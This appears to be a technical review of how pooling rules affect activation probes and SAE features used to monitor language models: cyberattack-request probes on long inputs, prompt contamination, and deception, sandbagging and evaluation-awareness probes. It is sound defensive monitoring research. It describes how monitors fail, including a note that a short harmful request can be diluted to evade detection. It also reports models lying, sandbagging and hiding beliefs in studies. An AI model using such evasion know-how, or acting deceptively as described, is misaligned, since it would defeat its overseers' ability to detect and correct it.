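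The change had a similar effect in conversations with several turns. The mean probe missed 63% of attacks that developed over a conversation and flagged 8% of harmless conversations about security. With the moving average, the probe missed 5% of the attacks and flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the false alarms. Training through the mean constrains only the average score of a text, so a harmless conversation can contain a few high-scoring tokens without penalty as long as the rest are low, and a maximum picks out those tokens.

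Attention training leaves a similar gap, because it does little to correct the values of tokens with small weights. If a hard maximum replaces the weighted average when the probe is used, the weights no longer apply, and one of these uncorrected values can set the score. This probably explains much of the rise in the false alarm rate from zero to 43.97%. Using the hard maximum in training too lowered the rate to 7.76%.

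Matching the rules does not fully solve the problem. A hard-maximum probe with 20 sets of weights, trained and used with the same rule, still flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. Results for several hard-maximum designs also varied widely between random starting points, so a single figure for any of them is not very reliable.

The windowed probe was less sensitive to a change of pooling rule. Switching to a hard maximum after training lowered its rate of missed attacks from 3.03% to 1.73% (three more caught) and raised its false alarm rate from 1.23% to 1.85% (five more). Its training already uses a maximum, so the probe is penalized for a high-scoring passage anywhere in a harmless text. But with 20 sets of weights, the same switch raised false alarms from 1.0% to 6.53%.

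The best probe depends on the kind of attack. The windowed probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 5% for the moving-average probe, and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories, compared with 14%. Some of that difference arises because the moving-average probe flags all inputs more readily.

Kramár and colleagues also had a language model write and refine about 2,500 probe designs in an automated search. The search arrived at maximum-like pooling without instructions to use it, and its final design had errors of 4.76% / 1.72% on long inputs. They trained this probe only on shorter texts, but the search used feedback from some long inputs, so this result is weaker evidence that a design can generalize from short texts to long ones.

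### How much of the failure is the threshold?

All of these error rates depend on thresholds chosen without long inputs. A probe could rank long attacks above long harmless inputs and still fail because the threshold is in the wrong place.

An appendix to the Gemini study gives some evidence on this. The team repeated the selection of probes and thresholds with missed attacks counting one-fifth as much as before, which favors higher thresholds. The long-input results changed as follows:

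| Probe | Original selection | Stricter on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-trained, hard maximum | 0.0% / 43.97% | 2.16% / 3.82% |
| Moving average | 1.73% / 13.55% | 4.76% / 4.19% |
| Windowed attention | 3.03% / 1.23% | 9.96% / 0.37% |
| Attention | 87.88% / 0.0% | 92.21% / 0.0% |
| Mean | 99.13% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.0% |

The hard-maximum probe produced over 90% fewer false alarms and missed only five of the 231 attacks. It must have been ranking most long attacks above most long harmless inputs, so much of its poor result came from calibration. The comparison is imperfect because the new weighting may also have selected a probe from a different starting point.

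Raising the threshold would make the attention and mean probes miss more attacks. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long inputs, so there is room to lower its threshold there, but the published error rates don't show how many more attacks it would catch. Lowering the mean probe's threshold would probably help less. A 100-token request would have to score 9,000 points above the surrounding code to raise the average of a 900,000-token input by one point, and differences between codebases could easily hide a smaller shift.

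Developers can correct a probe's threshold without training on long inputs, which avoids most of the 22-fold training cost. They can run the finished probe on harmless inputs of the relevant length to see how high its scores go. The windowed probe has less need for a threshold that rises with input length than a plain maximum does, since its false alarm rate was 0.7% on short inputs and 1.23% on long ones.

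### Shorter inputs, where attention does well

Attention pooling had seemed to work well in earlier research. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 texts that GPT-4o had written, ranging from about 20 to 200 words. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, mental health posts and conversations in which a model uses tools. GPT-4o also labeled these datasets, and the team balanced each one so that half of it was high-stakes.

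Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with similar scores, and using only the last token did worst. The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. The plain maximum and a 40-token windowed average came close to the best methods on only one dataset, a small set of doctor-patient dialogues.

This ranking differs from the Gemini results for two likely reasons. First, the longest inputs had about 4,000 tokens, less than half a percent of the average length in the Gemini tests, so dilution had much less effect. Second, the probes were built to detect different properties. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes of a conversation often requires context from all of it, which favors rules that use every token. A request for attack code, by contrast, can be a single sentence in an otherwise ordinary input.

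Even so, their probe showed signs of dilution. Its score could drop when they embedded a high-stakes request in a low-stakes one, for example by asking for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people.

The probe was also better at ranking inputs than it would be as a stand-alone alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. The probe's probabilities were mostly too low relative to GPT-4o's labels, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss more cases than one would expect from the AUROC. Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the target datasets improved the probes noticeably, which fits the Gemini finding that attention works on long inputs once it has been trained on them.

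EleutherAI compared the rules on two small Gemma models. The mean generally beat the last token on a collection that included news articles, product reviews and questions to a bank, but the last token generally did better on a second collection, Neurons in a Haystack. An attention probe with eight sets of weights mostly outperformed the mean on the first collection, while a probe with only one set had mixed results. On the second, attention beat the mean but was not clearly better than the last token.

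That last result is surprising because last-token pooling is a special case of attention pooling, yet training did not reliably find that solution or a better one. The attention probe for Gemini had a more severe version of the same problem. It could represent a rule that works on long inputs but did not learn one from short texts.

### Why isolated peaks cause false alarms

When a text's score is the maximum of its token scores, one token wrongly given a high score is enough to flag the whole text. Probes trained on labels for whole exchanges are especially likely to make this error on technical vocabulary. For example, a pathogen's name appears far more often in requests for weapons than in ordinary chat, so a probe can reduce its training error by giving the name itself a high score, even though biologists and novelists use it too.

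Cunningham and colleagues trained the sliding-window probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by averaging its scores over each 16-token window and comparing every average with the label of the whole exchange. Errors on high-scoring windows counted more.

The weighting lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless even when the exchange later turns harmful. With equal weights, a probe that saw the same opening in one harmful and one harmless exchange would learn to give a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. In an exchange that stays harmless, the weighting concentrates the correction on the probe's highest scores, which are the ones that could cause a false alarm.

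Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information about weapons from a model. They cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens and set each threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best, with attacks succeeding about 1.4% of the time. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separately trained classifiers did.

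He and colleagues set out to fix that weakness with their eight-window average and their penalty for uneven scores. They tested both on three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is roughly the share of harmful exchanges caught, averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. On biology-related tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Training rule | Score |
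|---|---|
| Windowed attention, as in the Gemini study | 56.5% |
| Sliding window | 65.4% |
| Sliding window, with penalty | 69.0% |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8% |
| Eight highest windows, with penalty | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement over the sliding window came from using eight windows. The 56.5% for windowed attention is the average of two very different results. It scored 93.4% when the harmless examples were ordinary chats, close to the new method's 96.0%. It scored 19.6% when both the harmful and harmless conversations were about biology, while the new method scored 68.3%.

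A low false alarm rate on one kind of harmless text is weak evidence of a low rate on another. In the Gemini study, the windowed probe flagged 1.23% of long coding inputs, but 6.7% of short, legitimate questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless conversations on the subject.

### What requiring agreement costs

Requiring several segments to look harmful protects against a single misleading word, but it can also hide a short harmful passage. In the earlier example, ten neighboring tokens each score 4 points higher than usual, which raises the best 16-token window by 2.5 points. If the eight windows could not overlap, only one might contain the passage, and the pooled score would rise by about 0.3. An attacker could exploit this dilution by keeping the harmful request short.

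He and colleagues avoid this loss because their windows can overlap. Eight neighboring windows cover only 23 tokens in total, and the ten-token passage raises their average by almost the full 2.5 points. But a single spike can also make all eight windows score high, so the formula doesn't require separate parts of a text to agree. The improvement may come mostly from how the formula shapes the token scores during training, when it corrects several high windows at once.

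At inference, the probe from He and colleagues uses a moving average instead. It worked best with a weight of 0.1 on the newest token, the lowest value they tried, and got steadily worse as they raised the weight to 0.7. Kramár and colleagues used 0.5, which smooths much less. Too little smoothing may therefore explain some of their moving-average probe's false alarms, although the two teams used different probes and inputs of very different lengths. The weapons-related exchanges in the tests by He and colleagues averaged about 3,000 tokens.

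Their other experiments also show a limit to how much agreement helps. Going from four windows to eight improved detection, but going to 16 made it worse, which they attribute to weak or irrelevant windows diluting the evidence. Also applying the penalty for uneven scores to harmful exchanges generally reduced performance, because the evidence can be in separate places, such as a request near the start and further details much later. The new method did slightly worse than the best alternative on the high-stakes datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, where texts averaged about 300 tokens.

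Probes that use the new method still rely on vocabulary. He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts that placed alarming biological terms in contexts such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe did worse on these than on the main biology tests. The new method's AUROC was 1.5 points higher than the sliding window's on Llama and 2.7 points higher on Qwen3-8B. A language model they fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse, so pooling is not the only cause of the problem.

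Long professional discussions full of technical terms remain the hardest harmless texts for probes to classify correctly, because they have no isolated peak in the scores for pooling to suppress. Most of the probes also flagged conversations in which players wanted advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Many segments of these conversations can get high scores because the subject sounds dangerous, even though the player only wants to win a game.

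## Does a pooled feature describe the model's behavior or the prompt?

Words in a prompt can raise a feature's pooled score even when the model's response is unremarkable. Prompt contamination occurs when an analyst takes such a score to describe the model's behavior. Pooling over the response alone removes the most obvious cause, but the prompt still affects the response's activations and wording.

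### Three routes from the prompt to the score

A pooled feature can reflect the prompt in three ways. The simplest is that the analyst pools over the whole transcript, so prompt tokens count toward the score. Second, attention makes each response token's activation depend on everything before it, so the activation can hold information about the prompt even if the analyst pools only the response. Third, the response's wording can reflect the prompt, because a response usually discusses what the user asked about, and a model that refuses a request often names the thing it is refusing.

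An invented example shows the effect of including prompt tokens when pooling. Two transcripts each have 900 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens. In the first, the user asks for help with an assault and the model refuses. A violence feature scores 5 on each of 20 prompt tokens and 0.5 on each of two tokens in the refusal. In the second, the user makes a harmless request and the model responds with a threat, where the feature scores 5 on each of 20 response tokens. The feature scores 0 on all other tokens in both transcripts.

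| Pooling | Violent request, refused | Harmless request, threatening response |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, whole transcript | 5 | 5 |
| Mean, whole transcript | 0.101 | 0.1 |
| Maximum, response only | 0.5 | 5 |
| Mean, response only | 0.01 | 1 |

Over the whole transcript, the maximum is the same in both cases and the mean is slightly higher for the refusal. On a test set of such pairs, the maximum would detect threatening responses with an AUROC of 0.5 (counting ties as half), and the mean with an AUROC of 0. If the analyst masks the prompt, so that only response tokens are pooled, both AUROCs rise to 1. Masking also undoes some of the dilution, since removing the 900 prompt tokens raises the threat's mean tenfold.

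Presence pooling with a threshold of zero fails even after masking, because the two faint activations in the refusal are enough to mark the feature as present. The maximum can fail too. If the refusal quotes three words of the request and the feature scores 5 on each, the response-only maximum is 5 in both transcripts. The mean still separates them, at about 0.15 for the refusal and 1 for the other transcript, but only because the quotation is short. If the user had asked for a summary of a violent news story, an innocent response could have a mean of 1.

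### What masking leaves behind

The deception probe that Bajwa and Poesio trained depends on attention to the system prompt, because only the system prompt distinguishes its honest training examples from its deceptive ones. A developer may want this in a lie detector, since the same sentence can be a lie in one context and true in another. But a high score alone doesn't show whether the model is lying or has only been told to lie.

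Much of the variation in pooled response activations can be predicted from the prompt, before the model writes any of the response. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, took 500,000 prompts from a collection of real chats, had the open model Qwen3.5-9B respond to each one four times, and averaged the four mean-pooled response activations. On new prompts from the same collection, a linear map from the activation at the last prompt token explained 78% of the variation in these averages, and a neural network that used the activations of the whole prompt explained 88%. On a different set of prompts, which test how well models follow instructions, the figures were 50% and 72%.

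These percentages describe differences between prompts. Averaging four responses removes much of the variation among responses to the same prompt, and a lie that the model tells only some of the time would show up in that variation. So the result doesn't mean that the prompt determines 88% of the model's behavior.

It also does not separate the effect of attention from the effect of wording. A question about cooking leads to a response full of cooking terms, and those terms would affect the activations even if the response tokens carried nothing else from the prompt. In another experiment, prompt activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the pooled responses of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own prompt activations did. Much of the predictable part must therefore be information that a different model can also extract from the prompt, probably its subject,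 its language and the type of answer it calls for. An analyst who finds that a response-only feature differs between two sets of chats should check whether the users were asking about different things.

One way to block attention is to delete part of the prompt after the model has responded. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added an instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible" to a user's message and had the model respond. They then removed the instruction and averaged the probe's scores over the response. They did the same with the opposite instruction, and repeated the experiment for interest, focus and impulsivity. The scores for the two kinds of response differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significantly in 31. For a typical model, the gap was between 2.0 and 6.7 standard deviations, depending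 on the concept. Since the instruction was gone, the gap had to come from the words of the response. This is good evidence that the probe responds to what the model wrote, though not that the model was happy.

The prompt can also change how well a probe works. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait in activation space, such as assertiveness, depends on the character the model is prompted to play. Researchers usually fit probes while the model is acting as a standard assistant. If a probe gives low scores to a model playing a villain, the model may lack the trait, or the probe may no longer measure it correctly.

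### Scores that follow words

Wording causes errors even in probes that do well on their original test data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless test questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. Pooling over the response would not necessarily help, because a normal answer to the Python question also contains the word "kill".

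SAE features have a similar weakness. Several research groups had identified "reasoning features", which are more active in step-by-step solutions than in other text. But these solutions also have a distinctive vocabulary, with many sentences that start with "wait", "so" or "let". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features track the reasoning or the vocabulary.

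They took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut each to 64 tokens, and max-pooled every feature. They chose as candidates the 100 features with the largest standardized difference between the two sets. For each candidate, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into the web texts. Across 20 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this measurably raised the scores of 59% to 94% of the candidates.

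That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and the team tried several ways of inserting words and classified each feature by its strongest reaction. Large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, were less common. In the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, between 25 and 65 of the 100 candidates showed a large effect. Max pooling also makes the test easy to fail, since a single inserted word can set the score of the whole text.

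Ma and colleagues then examined 196 features that the inserted words had hardly affected. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detects, then write non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature and reasoning text meant not to. For instance, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine could activate a feature because the complaint began with "Okay". The team found counterexamples for all 196 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

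Their strict definition required a genuine feature to be insensitive to changes in vocabulary and style, and Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. The models' reasoning might also involve many features at once, which a test of single features would miss. But an analyst who finds one of these features in a transcript still can't conclude from it that the model was reasoning.

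But activations can contain information beyond vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that identify which capabilities a user's query calls for. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, while classifiers that used only the words were right about 62% of the time. Researchers therefore have to test each score separately to see whether it follows the words.

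### When the prompt is the right text to pool

Some claims are about the prompt. The Gemini probes for cyberattack requests monitor what users ask for, so they have to score the users' text. Including that text would contaminate the result only if someone reported the probes' alarm rate as the rate at which Gemini helps attackers.

Researchers also use the prompt to predict what a model is about to do. They usually take the activation at the last prompt token, just before the response starts. In a chat, this is often a control token that opens the assistant's turn, so it is the same in every transcript. Any information its activation contains about a particular request must have arrived through attention. In He and Jiralerspong's experiments, a linear prediction of the response from this one activation explained 78% of the variation, compared with 73% for the mean activation over the whole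 prompt.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on the last few tokens before the response to predict whether a model would solve a problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on math problems, the probes had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier using weighted word counts and 0.61 for one using only question length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for last-token probes on 444 programming tasks, and 0.657 for prompt length alone. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions and found that they also predicted whether the model's answers would be correct on other tests of factual knowledge. The probes' scores were strongly related to whether the model would answer "I don't know", so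 they may reflect the model's confidence.

A probe on the last token of the prompt gives the same score to every response the model might produce. If a model lies in 30% of its responses to a question, the best possible probe of this kind can estimate the 30%, but it can't identify which responses contain the lies. That requires information from the responses themselves.

Prediction also becomes harder when the model does more work after the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on math problems at three levels of reasoning effort. The AUROC of their linear probe fell from 0.78 at the lowest level to 0.64 at the highest. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at the highest level, so the prompt's activations may still have contained much of the information, but in a form that a linear probe can't use.

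### Accurate about the prompt, uninformative about behavior

A probe can detect something in the prompt almost perfectly without predicting how the model responds to it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small language models multi-step arithmetic problems. In some prompts, they replaced the assistant's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Probes on the prompt's activations distinguished these prompts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Using the last token or the mean made little difference.

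The clean and corrupted prompts were matched versions of the same 500 base problems, so a probe might have done well by memorizing problems. To test this, Goel and colleagues held out every version of some base problems from training, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.003. They also trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth, such as confusing hours with minutes, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91. The probes therefore probably detect errors in general and not just particular numbers.

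Among corrupted prompts, the probes still could not predict which errors would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). When the model redid the wrong step before continuing, the share of corrupted problems on which the probe fired fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%. The model's answers did not become more accurate, so the probe's score changed with the text of the prompt while the model's behavior stayed about the same.

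The prompt's activations may still contain information about coming mistakes. These probes had learned to detect corruption, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues trained theirs on success and failure and did find a signal. The estimates may also be imprecise, because an error could count as spoiling an answer only if the model solved the clean version of the problem. The models without extended reasoning solved just 23% to 31% of the clean versions.

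Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, has had similar problems. A model that recognizes tests might behave differently during them. Researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, but the two differ in format as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a last-token probe on length-matched benchmark questions and ordinary messages. A language model then rewrote ordinary messages as benchmark items, such as multiple-choice questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting messages in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect.

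When Devbunova included both formats in both classes during training, the 94.5% fell to 7.2%. The new probe also recognized every test question in conversational form, all of which the original probe had missed. But those questions all came from a single dialogue dataset, so the new probe may have partly learned to recognize that dataset.

A probe that detects test prompts may not predict how the model behaves on them. In the LessWrong post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a probe's score distinguished test prompts from others in new wordings with an AUROC of about 0.81 when formats were matched. The post then tested whether the score predicted which questions Llama-3.1-8B would deliberately get wrong when prompted to underperform. The AUROC was 0.54, which is indistinguishable from chance. Unreliable labels may partly explain this result, since two methods of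 identifying the deliberate errors agreed on only 54% of the 153 questions. These results are preliminary and come from one small model, but they show why an analyst needs to measure how well a score detects a prompt's framing separately from how well it predicts behavior.

### What a reader model adds

With a reader model, the activations come from the reader rather than the model under study, so a single reader can process text from any number of models. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as interpreting data, in contrast to the usual practice of training an SAE on the model one wants to understand.

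The features then describe the text as the reader processes it. If two models write the same sentence in response to the same prompt, the reader's activations are identical, even if one model made an honest mistake and the other was lying. The reader can help separate these cases only if the transcript contains evidence, such as a tool output that contradicts the claim. The transcripts in *AgentDecept* included a record of the agents' actions, so attention could carry that context into the assistant tokens that the probes scored. An analyst who gives the reader only the response avoids contamination through attention but also removes this evidence.

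If a model processes its own complete transcript again, it computes the same activations as when it generated the response, apart from rounding, because each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point. The activations can differ if the analyst shortens or edits the prompt. In the *Don't Ask* experiment, the probe scored each response in a different context from the one in which the model had generated it. The control was meant to change the context, but as a result the scores don't describe the model's state during generation.

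### Controls and what they rule out

An analyst can test whether the prompt affects the score through attention by placing the same response after different prompts and pooling only over the response. The wording is fixed and the prompt tokens are outside the pool, so any change in the score must come through attention. If the score stays the same, it describes the words of the response. For some properties, though, the score should change, because a claim like "I sent the label" can be true after one tool output and false after another. A better test for a lie detector is to vary parts of the prompt that don't affect whether the claim is true, such as the topic of an earlier exchange.

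The reverse control is to compare several responses sampled from one prompt. Since they share the prompt, it can't explain why some score higher. This is a demanding test for a lie-detection probe, because the probe can't succeed just by detecting which prompts tend to produce lies.

When the claim is about how two models differ, both should respond to the same prompts, so that the difference can't come from one model's users asking about violence more often. Masking the prompt tokens is still necessary. If a prompt token scores 5, the maximum over the whole transcript is at least 5 for both models, which hides any difference between responses whose own maximums are below 5. The whole-transcript mean also depends on response length. Suppose the feature scores 5 on 20 of 900 prompt tokens and 0 on all other tokens, including both responses. The mean is 0.1 for a model that writes 100 tokens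 and 0.05 for one that writes 1,100, although neither wrote anything violent.

Even with shared prompts, models differ in style, and those differences can be mistaken for differences in honesty. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested a detector for deliberate underperformance that used text embeddings (numerical summaries of what a model wrote). It caught 89% of cases when the texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognize which model wrote a text, and could even separate honest texts by two different models. Claims about when a given model is deceptive require comparing that model's own honest and deceptive texts.

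Sometimes the finding is that a behavior depends on the prompt. For example, Jiang and colleagues linked a stock phrase in the responses of the model Tulu-3 to specially formatted math prompts. Even then, the analyst needs to pool prompt features and response features separately to tell whether a feature came from the prompt or the response.

A text-only baseline tests whether activations improve predictions over the text alone. It can use word counts, text length or embeddings, and it should use the same text and train-test split as the probe. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the probes usually outperformed the baselines, but for one DeepSeek model on programming problems, word counts had an AUROC of 0.83 and the linear probe 0.81. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B on math, question length alone had an AUROC of 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. In such cases, the probe's AUROC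 gives no reason to think that the probe detects anything beyond the question's wording or length.

A probe that beats the word-count baseline must be using information that the baseline lacks, but that information could still come from the text. Word counts discard word order, for example, so a probe could do better by detecting negation or sarcasm. A language model that reads the same transcript and judges the same property is a stronger baseline because it can use those cues too.

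## How much does a deception result depend on which response tokens are pooled?

Changing which response tokens a deception probe averages can reverse a finding. In one experiment, putting responses into a fixed format raised the AUROC by 0.21 for a probe that averaged the whole response but lowered it by 0.19 for one that averaged only the last four tokens. Effects that large may be unusual. In a broader test of one fixed probe, the choice of response tokens changed the AUROC by less than 0.05, although the share of lies caught at a set threshold ranged from 23% to 55%. The prompts used to train a probe seem to matter more than the choice of tokens.

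### Apollo Research's probes

Many later deception probes follow the design in Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Apollo, an AI safety organization, trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations from paired texts. In each pair, the assistant states the same fact, once after an honest system prompt and once after a deceptive one. Bajwa and Poesio later adapted pairs of this kind. To score a new response, Apollo averaged the probe's output over the assistant's tokens.

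Each training statement stops before the word that would make it true or false, as in "The blue whale is the". Accounts differ on which tokens are used for training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as using every response token except the last five. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) cut the last five words from each fact and trained only on the last five tokens of what remained.

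Apollo Research tested the probe on responses in which the model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on an evaluation). Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests. But Apollo also describes failures. The probe gave high scores to honest confessions of earlier deception. In other cases, the scores on individual tokens were reasonable, but averaging them misclassified the response. This can happen when the lie is a small part of the response, because the other tokens dilute its scores.

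Pooling also affected Apollo's results through the threshold. Apollo described averaging the token scores within each of many ordinary responses, then setting the threshold so that 1% of those averages exceeded it. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the probe, they found that the released code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores from all the ordinary responses. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught in role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe and the response scores stayed the same.

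The correct threshold must have been higher, which can happen when the ordinary responses with the highest mean scores are short. Suppose 95 responses each have 200 tokens that all score 1, and five responses each have 10 tokens that all score 3. Only 0.3% of the tokens score 3, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 1. A threshold just above 1 would flag five of the 100 responses instead of the intended one.

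### A change of format with opposite effects

A researcher trained probes on Apollo's role-playing data and tested them on its sandbagging data, using five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The AUROCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, so the probes tended to rank the deceptive responses below the honest ones. The role-playing responses are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers with tags and written reasoning. The researcher suspected that averaging over whole responses had made the probes sensitive to this difference in format.

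A follow-up experiment in September 2026 tested the idea. The researcher replaced each sandbagging response with the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option that the original response had chosen. After early tests on two models, the researcher chose to compare pooling over the whole response with pooling over its last four tokens. The researcher then fixed the analysis plan and ran it on a third model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the original and replacement versions of 912 responses. Llama-3.3-70B had written the original responses, so the smaller model served as a reader model.

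| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The difference was still 0.395 after the researcher fixed an error in how the code had assembled some training responses. Someone would have concluded that the template helps the probe if they had tried only the first rule, or that it hurts if they had tried only the second. Neither rule produced a useful detector, since three of the four AUROCs are below 0.5 and the best is 0.577.

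The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because each rule had its own probe, trained on activations pooled in the same way. It doesn't isolate the effect of format either, because the template removed the reasoning along with the tags, and that reasoning was part of the basis for labeling a response as sandbagging. Removing only the tags had not noticeably improved the AUROC in the early tests. The researcher tried only one template, which always puts the answer at the end, where the four-token rule takes its activations. In the early tests on Gemma 2 9B, it barely changed the AUROC for whole responses. The final test covered only one model, from the same family as the one used to choose the four-token window.

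The labels also nearly match the source of the question. With only 50 exceptions, deceptive responses answered questions from a test of hazardous knowledge and honest ones answered questions from a test of general knowledge. A score based on the source alone had an AUROC of 0.946. In the template version, the responses are identical apart from the chosen answer, so the probe can separate them only by that answer or by what attention carries over from the prompt, including the question's subject. The probe's AUROC changed in the same directions within each set of questions, which is some evidence against the subject being the full explanation, but 50 exceptions are too few to rule that out.

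### One direction applied to different tokens

A cleaner test keeps the probe fixed and changes only the tokens it scores. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They built a probe without any labeled lies by subtracting the average response activation of the honest characters from that of the deceptive ones. They tested it on five datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers written by the tested models. They set the threshold so that 1% of responses to ordinary instructions scored above it.

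| Tokens scored | AUROC | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, mean | 0.899 | 41% | 2.5% |
| Highest-scoring 10%, mean | 0.908 | 53% | 5.7% |
| Maximum | 0.910 | 55% | 4.8% |
| First response token | 0.863 | 23% | 1.5% |
| Last response token | 0.880 | 42% | 11.0% |
| Token before the response | 0.825 | 38% | 7.9% |

The last column is calculated from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged.

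Mean and maximum pooling rank responses about equally well, but the maximum flags a third more lies. Part of that gain comes from its threshold being looser in practice, since it also flags almost twice as many honest answers. Using only the last token flags about as many lies as the mean but over four times as many honest answers, so a threshold set on ordinary instructions doesn't carry over well to these datasets.

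A probe applied to the token before the response has an AUROC of 0.825, even though the model has not written anything yet. Much of what this probe detects must therefore be in the prompt, such as whether the situation encourages lying. Attention can carry that information to every response token, which would explain why the choice of which response tokens to pool makes so little difference to the ranking.

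The best rule also depends on the layer. The table covers layer 40 of 80. At layer 20, the mean had the highest AUROC (0.887), followed by the maximum (0.858) and the first response token (0.753).

Including the reasoning that some models write before they answer had a larger effect. Al Zami and colleagues also evaluated their method on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition. Including the reasoning tokens raised the average AUROC from 0.705 to 0.799, which moved the probe from 11th to 3rd place among 30 entries. But a model can reveal a lie openly in its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to hide its belief about the user's gender, and it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the gender and should deny knowing it. Some of the gain from reasoning tokens may therefore come from lies that a person could detect by reading the text.

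### The position of the evidence

In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio compared three pooling rules on Llama-3.1-8B, using each rule for both training and testing. They distinguish deception that depends on context from deception that depends on content. In one deception test, called AI Liar, the assistant gives the same answer word for word in both members of a pair, and only the system prompt makes it true or false. For instance, a sales assistant assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt contains no cotton. In the other, Apollo's role-playing test, the situation is the same but one answer is honest and the other is a lie. These are the AUROCs of their logistic regression probes on data unlike the training set:

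| Test | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, identical answers | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, different answers | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

On both deception tests, mean pooling gave an AUROC about 0.15 higher than using the last token. This large gap depends on the type of probe. When Bajwa and Poesio used the difference between the two classes' average activations as the probe, the last token did slightly better than the mean on the role-playing test (0.669 against 0.654). The test with identical answers has only 54 examples, so small differences on it are weak evidence.

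Probes detect sycophancy better at the end of the response because the training replies follow a template and differ mainly in their final words. One reply on the math test is "I think 18 − 12 = 5", and its honest counterpart ends in 6. Averaging dilutes that difference with words that both replies share. The attention probe can learn to give the answer more weight, and in one example the answer received 38% of the total. The difference-of-averages probe had an AUROC of 0.879 with the last token and 0.802 with the mean.

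None of these probes would work as an alarm on the role-playing test, where the best one caught 8% of the lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Apollo's probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.964 on the same test, compared with 0.706 for the best probe on an 8-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains this gap, which is larger than the one between their pooling rules.

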